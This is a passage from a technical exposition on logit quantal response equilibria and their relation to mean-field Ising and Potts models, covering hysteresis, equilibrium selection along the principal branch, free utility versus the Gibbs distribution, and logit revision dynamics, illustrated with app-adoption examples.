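When βJ is between 2.746 and 3, an even split and a split with one leading app are both stable. At βJ = 2.8, the leader has about 70%. If the other two apps have equal shares, an app needs an expected share of about 46% before expectations and choices reinforce each other and make it the leader. If noise falls slowly in an evenly divided population, the split stays even until βJ reaches 3, where it becomes unstable and one app's share jumps to about 81%.

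The reason for the jump is a missing symmetry. With two apps, exchanging A and B turns m into −m, so the expansion for βJ at zero bias can contain only even powers: βJ = 1 + m²/3 + …. With three apps, a leader slightly above one third is not the mirror image of an app slightly below one third. Writing x = 1/3 + δ gives

βJ = 3 − (9/4)δ + (27/4)δ² + …

The term in δ is negative for a leader, so equilibria with a leader exist at values of βJ below 3. Those closest to the even split are unstable, and the leader's share in them is the share an app must reach to take off.

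Physicists know this equation from the Potts model, which generalizes the Ising model to spins with q possible states. Ostilli and Mukhamedov (2013), in *Continuous- and discrete-time Glauber dynamics*, derive it for a population in which all spins interact equally. They place the phase transition for three states at βJ = 4 ln 2, or about 2.773, where the Gibbs distribution begins to give more probability to the lopsided states than to the even one. The transition is first-order because the shares jump. The conditions for a QRE do not involve comparing equilibria, so they have no counterpart to this value.

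*Glauber Dynamics for the mean-field Potts Model* (Cuff, Ding and colleagues, 2012) gives a formula for the point at which lopsided states first appear. This point is below the Gibbs transition for three or more options and coincides with it for two. The paper's β is half the βJ used here. The following table compares the values of βJ for different numbers of options.

| Options | Lopsided equilibria appear | Gibbs distribution switches | Even split becomes unstable |
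|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.746 | 2.773 | 3 |
| 4 | 3.219 | 3.296 | 4 |
| 10 | 4.560 | 4.944 | 10 |

The range in which both an even split and a clear leader are stable widens as options are added. With ten apps, it extends from about 4.6 to 10.

Brock and Durlauf extended their model to several options in *Multinomial Choice with Social Interactions*. Blume and colleagues summarize the main result for equally attractive options, which is that there are at least three equilibria if βJ is greater than the number of options. The last column of the table gives this value. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary, since with ten options lopsided equilibria exist at less than half that value. Any one of ten apps could dominate a market with βJ = 6, but an economist who treated the condition as the threshold could conclude that the market had only one equilibrium. Blume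 and colleagues reason that the threshold should rise with the number of options because a person with more options is more likely to draw a large shock in favour of one of them. This is a good reason, but the value of βJ at which lopsided equilibria appear rises much more slowly than the value at which the even split stops being stable.

Near the critical noise level, two options are not a good enough approximation to many, though Lee and Lucas (2014), in *A simple model for multiple-choice collective decision making*, observe that most physicists who model social choice had assumed they were. With two equally good apps, a small lead in a stable market can mean that noise has just fallen below the critical level. No stable equilibrium has a small lead when there are three equally good apps, and an evenly divided market may already be able to support a dominant one.

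## Bias towards one option, hysteresis and the choice of equilibrium as noise falls

Even below the critical noise level, a large enough bias leaves the population with a single equilibrium. To find out how large, it helps to solve the Curie–Weiss equation for h instead of m:

h = T atanh(m) − Jm

Here atanh is the inverse of tanh. For any average choice m, this formula gives the one bias h at which m is an equilibrium. Above the critical noise level, h always rises with m, so each bias has one equilibrium. Below it, h rises, falls for middle values of m and then rises again, so any bias between the curve's local minimum and local maximum has three equilibria.

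The curve turns where T/(1 − m²) = J, or βJ(1 − m²) = 1. At these points tanh[β(h + Jm)] has a slope of exactly 1 as a function of m, and the social multiplier is infinite. Solving for m, and then for the size of the bias, gives

m* = ±√(1 − 1/βJ)

h*/J = √(1 − 1/βJ) − atanh(√(1 − 1/βJ))/βJ

These are the fold points, where a stable and an unstable equilibrium merge and vanish. The population has three equilibria when h is between −h* and h*. At βJ = 1.5, h* is about 0.138J, and at βJ = 2 it is about 0.266J. As noise falls to zero, h* approaches J, because without noise nobody leaves a unanimous crowd on the worse option as long as matching it is worth more than the bias. Leonidov and colleagues, who give these formulas, could not find a reference for them but remark that physicists must have known them for a long time.

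### A subsidy raised and withdrawn

Suppose J = 1 and β = 1.5, two apps, A and B, are equally good, and 93% of people use B. The makers of A start paying people to use it, raising the payment slowly and later withdrawing it just as slowly. A payment of 0.20 raises h by 0.10. People stay close to their current equilibrium for as long as it exists.

| Payment for using A | Share of A as the payment rises | Share of A as the payment falls |
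|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 93% |
| 0.10 | 9% | 94% |
| 0.20 | 12% | 95% |
| 0.26 | 17% | 96% |
| 0.28 | 96% | 96% |

At first, raising the payment wins the makers few users. When it reaches 0.277, the equilibrium with a B majority disappears and A's share jumps from 21% to 96%. That payment is about a sixth of the 1.72 that a person gives up by using A while 93% use B. A payment this small is enough because each new user makes A more attractive to others.

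Once the payment ends, A keeps 93% of users. If the payment had only reached 0.27, A's share would have fallen back to 7% afterwards. To win users back, the makers of B would have to pay people 0.277 to use B, and A's share would fall to 79% and then collapse to 4%. Physicists call this dependence on the past hysteresis, and magnetized iron is a well-known example.

The Curie–Weiss equation gives only the equilibria. It is a separate assumption that people stay near the current equilibrium until it vanishes at the fold point, and this assumption can fail. In a finite population, random revisions of choice may move people to another equilibrium before the fold point, and lasting differences in taste can break the jump into smaller avalanches.

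### The cusp

On a chart with bias on the horizontal axis and noise on the vertical axis, the fold points form two curves that converge as noise rises and meet at h = 0 and T = J. Near that point h* ≈ ⅔J(1 − T/J)^(3/2), so the curves share a tangent there and form a sharp tip, or cusp. A population has three equilibria inside the cusp and one outside it.

The chart shows a second way to move people from B to A, which is to go around the tip instead of pushing the bias through a fold point. If noise rises above T = J while there is no bias, the majority for B shrinks gradually to an even split. A small payment then tilts the population towards A, and if noise falls again while the payment lasts, the tilt grows into a large majority that remains after the payment ends. The share choosing A never jumps along this route, and in principle any payment, however small, is enough.

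Folds and cusps are the two simplest forms in catastrophe theory, which classifies how equilibria appear and vanish as conditions change smoothly. Harris, McCallum and Harre (2023), in *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria*, proved that no other forms occur in the logit equilibria of games with two players and two options.

### The principal branch

Game theorists have long looked for a principled way to choose among a game's Nash equilibria, and McKelvey and Palfrey proposed using noise. At β = 0, the only QRE gives every option equal probability. As β rises, the equilibrium moves along a continuous path called the principal branch. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that this path ends at a single Nash equilibrium in generic games, which exclude exceptional cases such as an exact tie between two options. The path can be interpreted as players starting out with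 no knowledge of the game and choosing more accurately as they gain experience. Gambit, a free software package for game theory, traces the branch numerically.

The branch is easy to follow in the Ising game. The table shows the share of players choosing A when A has a slight advantage, h = 0.05J.

| βJ | Principal branch | Second stable equilibrium | Unstable equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52% | – | – |
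| 1 | 75% | – | – |
| 1.21 | 87% | 29% | 29% |
| 1.5 | 94% | 9% | 42% |
| 2 | 98% | 3% | 45% |

The principal branch leads to everyone using A, which a physicist would call the solution aligned with the field. An even split is never an equilibrium for β > 0, because people who expected one would favour A, so the branch cannot cross to a majority using B. The other two equilibria appear together at βJ ≈ 1.21, where h* reaches 0.05J, and are not connected to the principal branch. As noise vanishes, one of them approaches everyone using B and the other approaches the mixed Nash equilibrium, in which 47.5% use A.

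Without a bias, the branch stays at the even split until βJ = 1, where it forks into the three equilibria, and following it does not determine which one is selected. Even a tiny bias removes the fork. With h = 0.001J, the branch bends towards A, and the other two equilibria appear separately from it at βJ ≈ 1.013.

Gavin, Cao and Paarporn (2024), in *An Analysis of Logit Learning with the r-Lambert Function*, studied two-strategy games within a single population and likewise found that coordination games go from one logit equilibrium to three as precision rises. This change is a pitchfork only in the unbiased case, although they use the term for the whole class. With a bias, the two new equilibria appear some distance from the existing one.

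### Risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had earlier suggested choosing the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game with two players and two options, this is the equilibrium where both players choose the option that gives the higher payoff against an opponent equally likely to choose either. Against such an opponent, the payoff difference in favour of A is 2h, so A is risk-dominant exactly when h is positive. The principal branch therefore selects the risk-dominant equilibrium in symmetric two-by-two coordination games with a bias.

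The selected equilibrium need not be the one with the higher payoffs. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, use a version of the Stag Hunt in which two hunters get 3 each if both hunt stag and 1.5 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the one who hunts hare gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Coding stag as +1 gives h = −0.125 and J = 0.625. The principal branch leads to hare, which is safer against an unpredictable partner but gives each hunter half the payoff of stag when both make the same choice. The stag equilibrium exists only when the noise level is below about 0.363.

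The principal branch may not select the risk-dominant equilibrium when the players have different amounts at stake. Turocy (2005) stated in *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* that it does so in two-by-two games generally. Zhang (2012) found an error in the proof and showed in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection* that the claim is false for asymmetric games.

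For example, suppose Ruth gets 14 and Omar 7 if both use A, and Ruth gets 26 and Omar 3 if both use B. They get nothing if they choose differently. Risk dominance here compares the products of the gains, 14 × 7 = 98 and 26 × 3 = 78, and favours A, but the principal branch leads to B. When noise is high, each reacts to a nearly random partner, so Ruth leans towards B and Omar towards A. Ruth has more at stake, so her choices become less random sooner as noise falls. Once she picks A less than 30% of the time, Omar also does better with B.

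Zhang and Hofbauer (2016), in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games*, give a different rule, which adds the square roots of the gains. The rule is exact for another kind of noise and a good approximation for logit. In the example, the sums are 6.39 for A and 6.83 for B. The branch does select the risk-dominant equilibrium if both players have the same total gain over the two options.

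It also does so if one option is both players' better reply to an even split, and this holds for many kinds of noise. Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, worked out when the selection is the same for every noise distribution that treats players and options alike. Wherever their conditions determine the selected equilibrium, it is risk-dominant. The example with Ruth and Omar falls outside those conditions.

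### How extra options change the selection

An option that no sensible player would choose can also change the result. Zhang starts from a symmetric game in which the first option earns 5 against itself and 2 against the second, while the second earns 1 against the first and 4 against itself. The first option is risk-dominant, and the branch selects it. He then adds a third option that is always worse than the second, but against which the second earns 7 and the first earns 0. At high noise, players choose the third option about a third of the time, which gives the second a large advantage, and the branch now ends there. Zhang proved that adding one such option is enough to make the branch select any strict symmetric equilibrium of a two-player symmetric game. (In a strict equilibrium, a player who switches alone always loses.)

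Even a copy of an existing option can do this. *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (2010) examines the problem. Suppose that an app store lists B twice, under two names, and that users of both versions can message each other. Each version has its own random shocks, so the log-odds of choosing A over B fall by ln 2, which is equivalent to a bias against A of (ln 2)/2β. If A has a real advantage of 0.05J, this bias outweighs it until βJ reaches about 6.9. By then B has an overwhelming majority, which survives as noise continues to fall. The second listing alone therefore makes the principal branch lead to B.

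This sensitivity is hard to accept in a theory of which equilibrium is reasonable, but less strange in one about people who start out confused, since they might pick whatever appears more often on the screen. Zhang also points to experiments in which strictly dominated options influenced which equilibrium subjects reached.

The branch also cannot always be read as a history of learning, because it can turn back towards higher noise. This happens with three apps when each has a payoff of J times its share and the first is worth an extra 0.002J. As noise falls, the first app's share grows to 38% at βJ ≈ 2.83. The branch then runs back to βJ ≈ 2.73 before turning towards low noise again. A population whose noise only falls cannot follow the branch back, so the first app's share would jump from 38% to about 73%.

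### Several logit equilibria with one Nash equilibrium

A game with a single Nash equilibrium can have several QRE. Harris and colleagues found multiple logit equilibria at intermediate precision in some of these games, including the prisoner's dilemma. They call the pattern a "pleated loop", in which extra equilibria branch off at one fork and rejoin at another that faces the opposite way.

For example, suppose two players get 6 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets 0.8. Defecting gains 4 against a cooperator but only 0.2 against a defector. In the Ising game, this gives h = −1.05 and J = −0.95. The negative h biases each player towards defection, and the negative J favours doing the opposite of the other player.

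At β = 5, there is an equilibrium in which both players cooperate about 8% of the time, and two in which one player cooperates about 26% of the time and the other about 0.3%. If Omar almost always defects, Ruth loses little by cooperating, so she often does it by mistake. Her mistakes make defection more profitable for Omar, which keeps him defecting. This lopsided pair of equilibria exists only for β between about 1.86 and 14.9. At lower β, choices are too noisy for the difference between Ruth's and Omar's situations to sustain it. At higher β, even a loss of 0.2 is enough to stop Ruth from cooperating. In this class of symmetric games, such a pair exists for some range of β if defecting gains more than about 11 times as much against a cooperator as against a defector.

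Gavin and colleagues found only one logit equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma at each precision. The two results are compatible because in a single population everyone has the same choice probabilities, which leaves only the equilibrium where both players cooperate 8% of the time.

### Changing the noise level on purpose

Since noise can remove an equilibrium, a temporary increase in noise can have a permanent effect. Wolpert, Harré and colleagues (2012), in *Hysteresis effects of changing the parameters of noncooperative games*, explored this in two-player games where each player has their own precision. In a logit equilibrium, multiplying a player's payoffs by some factor has the same effect on choices as multiplying that player's precision by the same factor, so a tax on payoffs works like extra noise.

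Suppose that A has an advantage of 0.05J and βJ = 1.5, but 91% of people are on B. A tax of 20% on all payoffs lowers βJ to 1.2, just below the value of 1.21 at which the B equilibrium disappears. About 87% of people then choose A, and 94% do after the tax is removed. The tax favours neither app, since it reduces h and J in the same proportion. It works only if it doesn't also reduce the random shocks. If the shocks are private tastes and the government could tax those too, people's choices would not change.

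Wolpert and colleagues trace such paths in the battle of the sexes, a coordination game in which the players prefer different equilibria, and in a version with the signs of all payoffs reversed. Raising taxes gradually and then removing them moves the players to an equilibrium that is better for both. Every small step benefits both players on some paths, but on others one player loses at first and might demand compensation. Wolpert and colleagues suggest financing this compensation with a bond that both players repay at the end.

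They also compared ways of choosing the path one step at a time. Letting each player adjust their rate independently always did worse than bargaining or a central regulator. Bargaining did better than the regulator when players cared mostly about the near future. These comparisons come from a few starting points on one surface of equilibria, so they support few conclusions about tax policy in general.

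If players are in a good equilibrium close to a fold in the same surfaces, a small disturbance can push them out of it, and restoring the original conditions does not bring them back. Wolpert and colleagues conclude that a society may do better to stay away from such folds, even if this lowers expected payoffs.

Leonardos and Piliouras study noise that agents add deliberately. In their model of smooth Q-learning, agents keep learning what each action earns and favour those that earn more, but also explore the others. The exploration rate corresponds to the noise level T, and the resting points of the process are QRE. If two agents hunting stag both raise their exploration rates above about 0.363 and then slowly reduce them to zero, they end up hunting hare, and their payoffs fall permanently from 3 to 1.5. Enough exploration by one agent alone has the same result.

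Exploration can also move agents out of a bad equilibrium. Leonardos and Piliouras proved that, for any factor, there are games in which a temporary period of exploration raises every agent's final payoff by at least that factor, and others in which it lowers every agent's final payoff by at least that factor. In two-by-two coordination games where both agents prefer the same equilibrium, enough exploration leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium, so its effect depends on whether that is the one they prefer. Timing also mattered in their simulations of the battle of the sexes, where changing one agent's exploration schedule while keeping the other's fixed could change which equilibrium the agents reached.

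They also simulated a game with ten actions per agent and random payoffs, starting from 100 different points. The runs first settled into many different equilibria. After one cycle of rising and falling exploration, all 100 runs ended at the same equilibrium, which in this game happened to be the best.

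## Equilibrium of beliefs compared with the Gibbs distribution

The game and the mean-field magnet have the same equation for the average, but in a QRE Ruth responds to how likely Omar is to choose A, whereas a spin responds to what the other spins are actually doing. Ruth's and Omar's choices are therefore independent given their beliefs, while interacting spins are correlated. The difference is largest in small populations.

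### Two people and two spins

Suppose Ruth and Omar have no bias, βJ = 2, and each chooses without seeing the other's choice. The condition for a QRE is m = tanh(2m), which has the solutions 0 and about ±0.958. Two spins with the same coupling have only one Gibbs distribution, which gives each configuration a probability proportional to e² if the spins agree and e⁻² if they differ.

| | Both on A | Both on B | On different apps |
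|---|---|---|---|
| QRE with m = 0 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| QRE with m ≈ 0.958 | 95.8% | 0.05% | 4.2% |
| QRE with m ≈ −0.958 | 0.05% | 95.8% | 4.2% |
| Gibbs distribution | 49.1% | 49.1% | 1.8% |

The Gibbs distribution has a mean of 0, like the first QRE. The correlation between the two spins is tanh 2, or about 0.964, under the Gibbs distribution and zero in any QRE.

The game can thus have a lopsided equilibrium with only two players, whereas a magnet without a field has one only in the limit of infinitely many spins. Reversing every spin leaves the magnet's energy unchanged, so each configuration is exactly as likely as its mirror image, and the mean is zero in any finite magnet at any temperature above zero. In the game, a shared expectation is enough to break the symmetry between the apps, because if Ruth and Omar both expect A, both have a reason to choose it. The symmetry of the game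 only guarantees another equilibrium in which they both expect B.

The Gibbs distribution also differs from a coin toss between the two lopsided equilibria. If Ruth and Omar watched a coin land and then played the A equilibrium on heads and the B equilibrium on tails, each app would get half of the choices and the correlation would be about 0.917. They would still choose different apps 4.2% of the time, because Omar cannot see when Ruth makes an unusual choice. The two spins differ only 1.8% of the time, because a spin responds when its neighbour takes an unusual value.

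The discrepancy remains when there is a bias. With the payoffs from the first example, where h = 0.2, J = 1 and β = 2, both players choose A with probability 82% and both choose B with probability 17% under the Gibbs distribution. App A gets 83% of choices overall, compared with 99%, 29% and 6% in the three QRE of the same game.

Choices in a QRE are independent only because the shocks are independent. Leonidov and colleagues point out that dependent shocks would require a joint distribution of choices, as in a correlated equilibrium. Ui (2001), in *Correlated Quantal Responses and Equilibrium Selection*, analyses games with such shocks. He uses them to connect two results that seem to conflict. QRE are unique when noise is large, but in "global games", where players receive slightly different information about the same uncertain payoffs, equilibrium is unique when noise is small. Dependent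 shocks still don't make the game equivalent to an Ising model, because they can correlate choices without any interaction between players. If Ruth and Omar saw the same advertisement for A this morning, their choices may be correlated even if neither cares what the other does.

### Free utility

A single quantity, free utility, leads to both the QRE and the Gibbs distribution. It is the expected potential plus T times the entropy of choices. Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. For a person whose average choice is m, it is

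S(m) = −[(1 + m)/2] ln[(1 + m)/2] − [(1 − m)/2] ln[(1 − m)/2]

This is zero if the person always chooses the same app and ln 2, about 0.693, if both are equally likely.

Suppose A is worth x more than B to Ruth, and she chooses A with probability p. The p that maximizes px + T × the entropy of her choice satisfies ln[p/(1 − p)] = βx, which is the logit rule. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (2022) accordingly describes a QRE as a situation in which each player maximizes expected payoff plus T times the entropy of their own choice, given the others' probabilities.

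This holds even if Ruth does not value randomness. With extreme-value shocks, T times the entropy equals the average shock to the option she picks, minus the average shock to an option whether or not she picks it. If she always used A, she would get only average shocks, but she gets better ones by switching to B on the days when B happens to suit her. This gain is one explanation for the entropy term, which Leonidov and colleagues had noted was unexplained in the economic literature.

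In a potential game, a change in one player's probabilities changes the expected potential by as much as it changes that player's expected payoff. When choices are independent, the free utility of the Ising game is

F = Σ hᵢmᵢ + ½ Σ Jᵢⱼmᵢmⱼ + T Σ S(mᵢ)

where the second sum counts each pair twice, Jᵢⱼ = Jⱼᵢ, and everyone has the same noise level. The derivative of S(m) is −atanh(m), so setting the derivative of F with respect to mᵢ to zero gives

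hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼmⱼ = T atanh(mᵢ), or mᵢ = tanh[β(hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼmⱼ)]

This is the QRE condition for player i, so the QRE of a potential game are exactly the stationary points of free utility among independent choice distributions.

Physicists use the same calculation, which they call the mean-field variational method, to approximate a magnet. They look for the independent distribution with the lowest free energy, which is the negative of free utility. Statisticians use the method to approximate other joint distributions that are too complicated to compute. *Correlated Equilibria for Approximate Variational Inference in MRFs* (2016) shows that their standard step-by-step algorithm is equivalent to players in a suitable game taking turns to make their best response.

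If we drop the requirement of independence and maximize free utility over all joint distributions, we get the Gibbs distribution. *An Instability in Variational Inference* describes this larger problem as convex, which explains why it has only one solution. Any mixture of two joint distributions is another joint distribution, and its free utility is never lower than the average of the two. This argument fails for independent distributions because a mixture of two of them is usually not independent. The coin toss between Ruth and Omar's lopsided equilibria is an example. Free utility can therefore have several separate maxima among independent distributions.

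With J = 1 and T = 0.5, so that βJ = 2 as before, free utility is 0.693 at the even split and 1.020 at each lopsided QRE. The coin toss between the two lopsided QREs raises free utility to 1.350, close to the Gibbs distribution's 1.356. A lopsided QRE therefore falls short of the Gibbs distribution almost entirely because it lacks the uncertainty about which app the pair will use.

### Stochastic potential

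Economists call free utility the stochastic potential. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Minimum-effort coordination games*, applied it to games in which players choose any effort within a range and everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort. As long as effort costs each player little enough, it is a Nash equilibrium for all players to choose the same effort, whatever its level. They proved that the logit equilibrium is nevertheless unique and maximizes the stochastic potential.

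As noise vanishes, maximizing stochastic potential becomes maximizing the ordinary potential. Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, apply this to a game in which each of n players pays c per unit of effort. If everyone chooses effort e, the potential is e − nce, because it counts the shared benefit once but every player's cost. The potential is highest at the lowest effort if nc > 1 and at the highest effort if nc < 1. At a cost of 0.4, two players should therefore choose the highest effort and three players the lowest, although in both cases the Nash equilibria are the same set of common effort levels. In symmetric games with two players and two options, the equilibrium with the highest potential is the risk-dominant one.

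*Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium* (Anderson, Goeree and Holt, 2004) extended the idea to potential games in general. Its players keep adjusting their decisions towards higher expected payoffs, with random disturbances. The stochastic potential never falls during this process, and an equilibrium is stable exactly when it is a strict local maximum of that potential. An unstable QRE must be a saddle point, not a local minimum as the paper describes it. The expected potential is linear in any one player's probabilities and entropy is strictly concave in them, so every QRE is a maximum with respect to changes by a single player. At Ruth and Omar's even split, free utility rises if they both start to favour A, but falls if only Ruth does, because her choice becomes more predictable and she gains nothing while Omar is equally likely to be on either app.

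Anderson and colleagues let players respond to expected payoffs because subjects in most experiments meet a new partner every round, so they have more reason to respond to how people usually behave than to the last person they met. If the same people played together repeatedly, they might respond to each other's actual decisions. A single equation for the joint distribution of everyone's decisions would then replace the separate equations for each player.

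Campbell (2005) analysed this second case in *A Gibbsian Approach to Potential Game Theory* and obtained the Gibbs distribution. His players also move towards higher payoffs with random disturbances, so the result differs because of what they respond to. Campbell remarks that maximizing the function used by Anderson and colleagues is identical to minimizing free energy. This is true only if the minimization is also limited to independent distributions, since otherwise it gives the Gibbs distribution.

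### Why the two accounts agree in large populations

For uniform interaction, the difference between the accounts becomes much smaller as the population grows. Blume and Durlauf, in *Equilibrium Concepts for Social Interaction Models*, give the Gibbs probability that N people's choices have a particular sum. It is the probability of one configuration with that sum, multiplied by the number of such configurations. The logarithm of this number is close to N × S(m) when N is large, so the probability of an average choice m is roughly proportional to

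exp{Nβ[hm + Jm²/2 + T × S(m)]}

The expression in square brackets is free utility per person when everyone has the average choice m. Its derivative is zero where h + Jm = T atanh(m), which is the Curie–Weiss equation again. The most likely averages in the Gibbs distribution are therefore QRE. Because N multiplies the exponent, other averages become extremely unlikely as N grows.

The correlation between two people's choices also changes with N. If Ruth has only Omar to match, she puts her full interaction strength J on his choice. In a population of N, she puts only about J/N on each other person's choice, so in a city of a million, Omar's choice has almost no effect on hers. When N is large and there is only one QRE, the Gibbs distribution and the QRE agree on the average choice, and any two people's choices are almost independent in both.

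Even then, the two accounts differ in the variance of the average choice. At βJ = 0.8 with no bias, the average choice is close to 0 in both, but its variance is 1/N in the QRE and about 1/[N(1 − βJ)] in the Gibbs distribution, which is five times as large. This factor of 5 equals the social multiplier found earlier at this noise level. In a city of a million, the standard deviation is 0.001 in the QRE and about 0.0022 in the Gibbs distribution. The extra variance comes from correlations between residents, which are only about four in a million for each pair but add up over half a trillion pairs.

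Below the critical noise level, an unbiased population has two equally likely average choices. At βJ = 2 these are close to ±0.958, and for large N the Gibbs distribution is almost an equal mixture of the two lopsided QRE. The correlation between two people's choices then approaches 0.958², or about 0.917, rather than zero, because we can infer from one person's choice which way the population probably went.

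In a large population, a small bias toward A makes a majority for A almost certain under the Gibbs distribution, but it does not rule out a QRE with a majority for B. Let h = 0.05J. With two people, both choosing A is about 1.5 times as likely as both choosing B. With a hundred people, a majority for A is about 200 million times as likely as a majority for B. A QRE with a large majority for B exists in both cases, and also with a million people, because people who expect most others to choose B will mostly choose B themselves. How long a real population could stay near that equilibrium depends on how people revise their choices, which the Gibbs distribution alone does not describe.

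### What happens to the even split

The even split is always a QRE of the unbiased game, but below the critical noise level it is the minimum between the two peaks of the Gibbs distribution. With ten people and βJ = 2, the QRE with m = 0 gives a five-to-five split a probability of 25%, compared with 0.15% in the Gibbs distribution. In the Gibbs distribution for a hundred people with the same βJ, a split of 98 to 2 in favour of A is about 10¹⁵ times as likely as an even split.

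Chance produces a small majority in almost any group. When people choose simultaneously, based on what they expect others to do, nobody can respond to this majority. If they all expect an even split, each chooses at random and the outcome is close to even, as they expected. When people respond to one another's actual choices instead, a small majority attracts more people.

Blume and Durlauf also conclude that the m = 0 solution does not appear in the Gibbs distribution, on the grounds that evenly divided configurations have the lowest probability at every value of β. This is true of each configuration individually, but there are more evenly divided configurations than configurations with any other average. Above the critical noise level, their number outweighs their low individual probability, so averages near zero are the most likely.

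Leonidov appears to reach a different conclusion in his study of likelihood equilibria, which are the most probable outcomes for given expectations. If everyone expects an average of mᵉ, the logarithm of the probability of an average m is, apart from a constant,

N[βm(h + Jmᵉ) + S(m)]

As in the Gibbs distribution, the entropy term comes from counting configurations. The most probable average is again tanh[β(h + Jmᵉ)], and it is a QRE when expectations are correct. Leonidov finds that every solution is a maximum, including the even split below the critical noise level.

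The two results are consistent because his formula holds the expected average mᵉ fixed as m varies. The second derivative per person is then −1/(1 − m²), which is always negative, so the even split is the most likely outcome when people expect it. In the Gibbs distribution, people respond to the actual average, so the interaction changes with m and the second derivative is βJ − 1/(1 − m²). At the even split this equals βJ − 1, which is positive below the critical noise level, so the even split is then a local minimum of the probability.

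Leonidov derives the same equilibria from a partition function, the sum of unnormalized probabilities from which physicists calculate a system's properties. His sum also holds expectations fixed, so it describes independent spins in a constant field. He must then separately require their average to be consistent with that field, as Weiss did. The link to the magnet is therefore weaker than the use of a partition function suggests.

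### When there is no Gibbs distribution

Two spins in a magnet share a single coupling, but two people may care about matching each other to different degrees. Blume and Durlauf examine what this does to a model in which people respond to actual choices. They define a Gibbs equilibrium as a joint distribution in which each person's choice follows the logit rule given what everyone else has chosen. (They hope that the name "will not become conventional".) As an example of such a model they cite work on crime by Edward Glaeser, Bruce Sacerdote and José Scheinkman. With logit choice, they find that a Gibbs equilibrium exists only if

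βᵢJᵢⱼ = βⱼJⱼᵢ

for every pair of people, where Jᵢⱼ is the weight that person i puts on matching person j. Biases can differ freely.

Two people are enough to see why. Suppose that Ruth and Omar both have J = 1 and no bias, but Ruth's precision is 2 and Omar's is 1. When Omar moves from B to A, the log-odds that Ruth chooses A should rise from −4 to 4, an increase of 8. When Ruth moves from B to A, Omar's log-odds should rise from −2 to 2, an increase of 4. But in any joint distribution of two binary choices, these two increases are equal, because both are the logarithm of

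P(both on A) × P(both on B) / [P(only Ruth on A) × P(only Omar on A)]

No joint distribution can satisfy both requirements. This game has a potential, so a potential does not guarantee a Gibbs equilibrium when players differ in precision. A potential is enough for the variational description of QRE, because Anderson and colleagues allow each player's entropy to have its own noise level.

Blume and Durlauf's example has three people with equal precision. Let Omar sit between Ruth and Mei. Ruth and Mei each care only about matching Omar, while he cares about matching the average of the two. Omar therefore puts weight J/2 on each of them, and they each put weight J on him.

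If a Gibbs equilibrium existed, we could compare the probability that everyone is on B with the probability that Ruth and Omar are on A while Mei is on B. The logarithm of the ratio would be β times the sum of the payoff gains as Ruth and Omar switch, and it could not depend on who switches first.

- If Ruth switches first, she gains 2(h − J), because Omar is still on B. Omar then gains 2h, because his two neighbours are on different apps. The sum is 4h − 2J.
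- If Omar switches first, he gains 2(h − J), because both neighbours are on B. Ruth then gains 2(h + J) by joining him. The sum is 4h.

The sums are equal only if J = 0, so there is no Gibbs equilibrium when the three people care about each other's choices. With h = 0 and βJ = 2, the first order would make the mixed configuration 0.018 times as likely as everyone choosing B, and the second would make the two equally likely.

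A QRE requires only that the averages be consistent, which causes no difficulty here. The conditions are m = tanh[β(h + Jm_Omar)] for Ruth and Mei, and m_Omar = tanh[β(h + Jm)] for Omar. At βJ = 2 with no bias (h = 0), all three have the same average in every solution, and that average is 0 or about ±0.958, as for two people.

Either of two changes would restore the Gibbs equilibrium on the line. Omar could choose with twice the precision of the others, which would make the products in the condition equal. Or he could put a weight of J on each neighbour instead of splitting J between them. Blume and Durlauf note that without this splitting a Gibbs equilibrium exists on any network, but people with more neighbours then have a stronger overall desire to conform, which may or may not be realistic. With splitting and equal precision, a Gibbs equilibrium requires people who interact to have the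 same number of neighbours, as they do on a ring.

Even with uniform interaction and the same precision for everyone, one person with a different desire to conform, J, is enough to rule out a Gibbs equilibrium. There is also no Gibbs equilibrium if Ruth wants to use the same app as Omar but Omar wants to avoid Ruth. Without noise, they would keep switching apps in response to each other's actual choices. Logit choice makes their behaviour less predictable but does not produce a consistent joint distribution, whereas there is a QRE in which both choose at random.

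Blume and Durlauf compare these concepts with Nash equilibrium and with the long-run distribution that results when people revise their choices one at a time.

| Concept | What people respond to | Joint behaviour | Existence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Others' probabilities, without noise | Independent | Always, if players can randomize |
| QRE | Others' probabilities | Independent | Always |
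| Gibbs equilibrium | Others' actual choices | Usually correlated | Only if βᵢJᵢⱼ = βⱼJⱼᵢ |
| Long-run distribution of revisions | Others' current choices | Usually correlated | Always, with logit noise |

They doubt that Gibbs equilibrium is a particularly useful concept, because it requires people to be so similar. They also note that without noise there may be no equilibrium, since best responses can cycle. They would find these models unsatisfactory if noise were the only reason an equilibrium existed. They still consider the models important for empirical work, because whenever a Gibbs equilibrium exists, it is also the long-run distribution of revisions.

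## How populations move between equilibria

The Curie–Weiss equation gives a population's equilibria, but not the path to them or the time it takes to leave one. Both depend on how and when people revise their choices.

### Revising one at a time

*The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction* (Blume, 1993) brought the standard rule into game theory. In Blume and Durlauf's explanation, each person has an alarm clock that rings at random moments, on average once per unit of time. When Ruth's clock rings, she looks at what everyone else is using, picks an app by logit choice and keeps it until the clock rings again. Economists call this logit dynamics, and physicists call it Glauber dynamics. Engineers who want robots to coordinate call it log-linear learning, as do Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026) in *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality*. Here, a round is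 the time in which each person revises once on average.

Ruth is myopic under this rule. She ignores that others will revise their choices before her clock rings again. She also responds to their actual choices, as a spin does, so the long-run result is the Gibbs distribution rather than a QRE.

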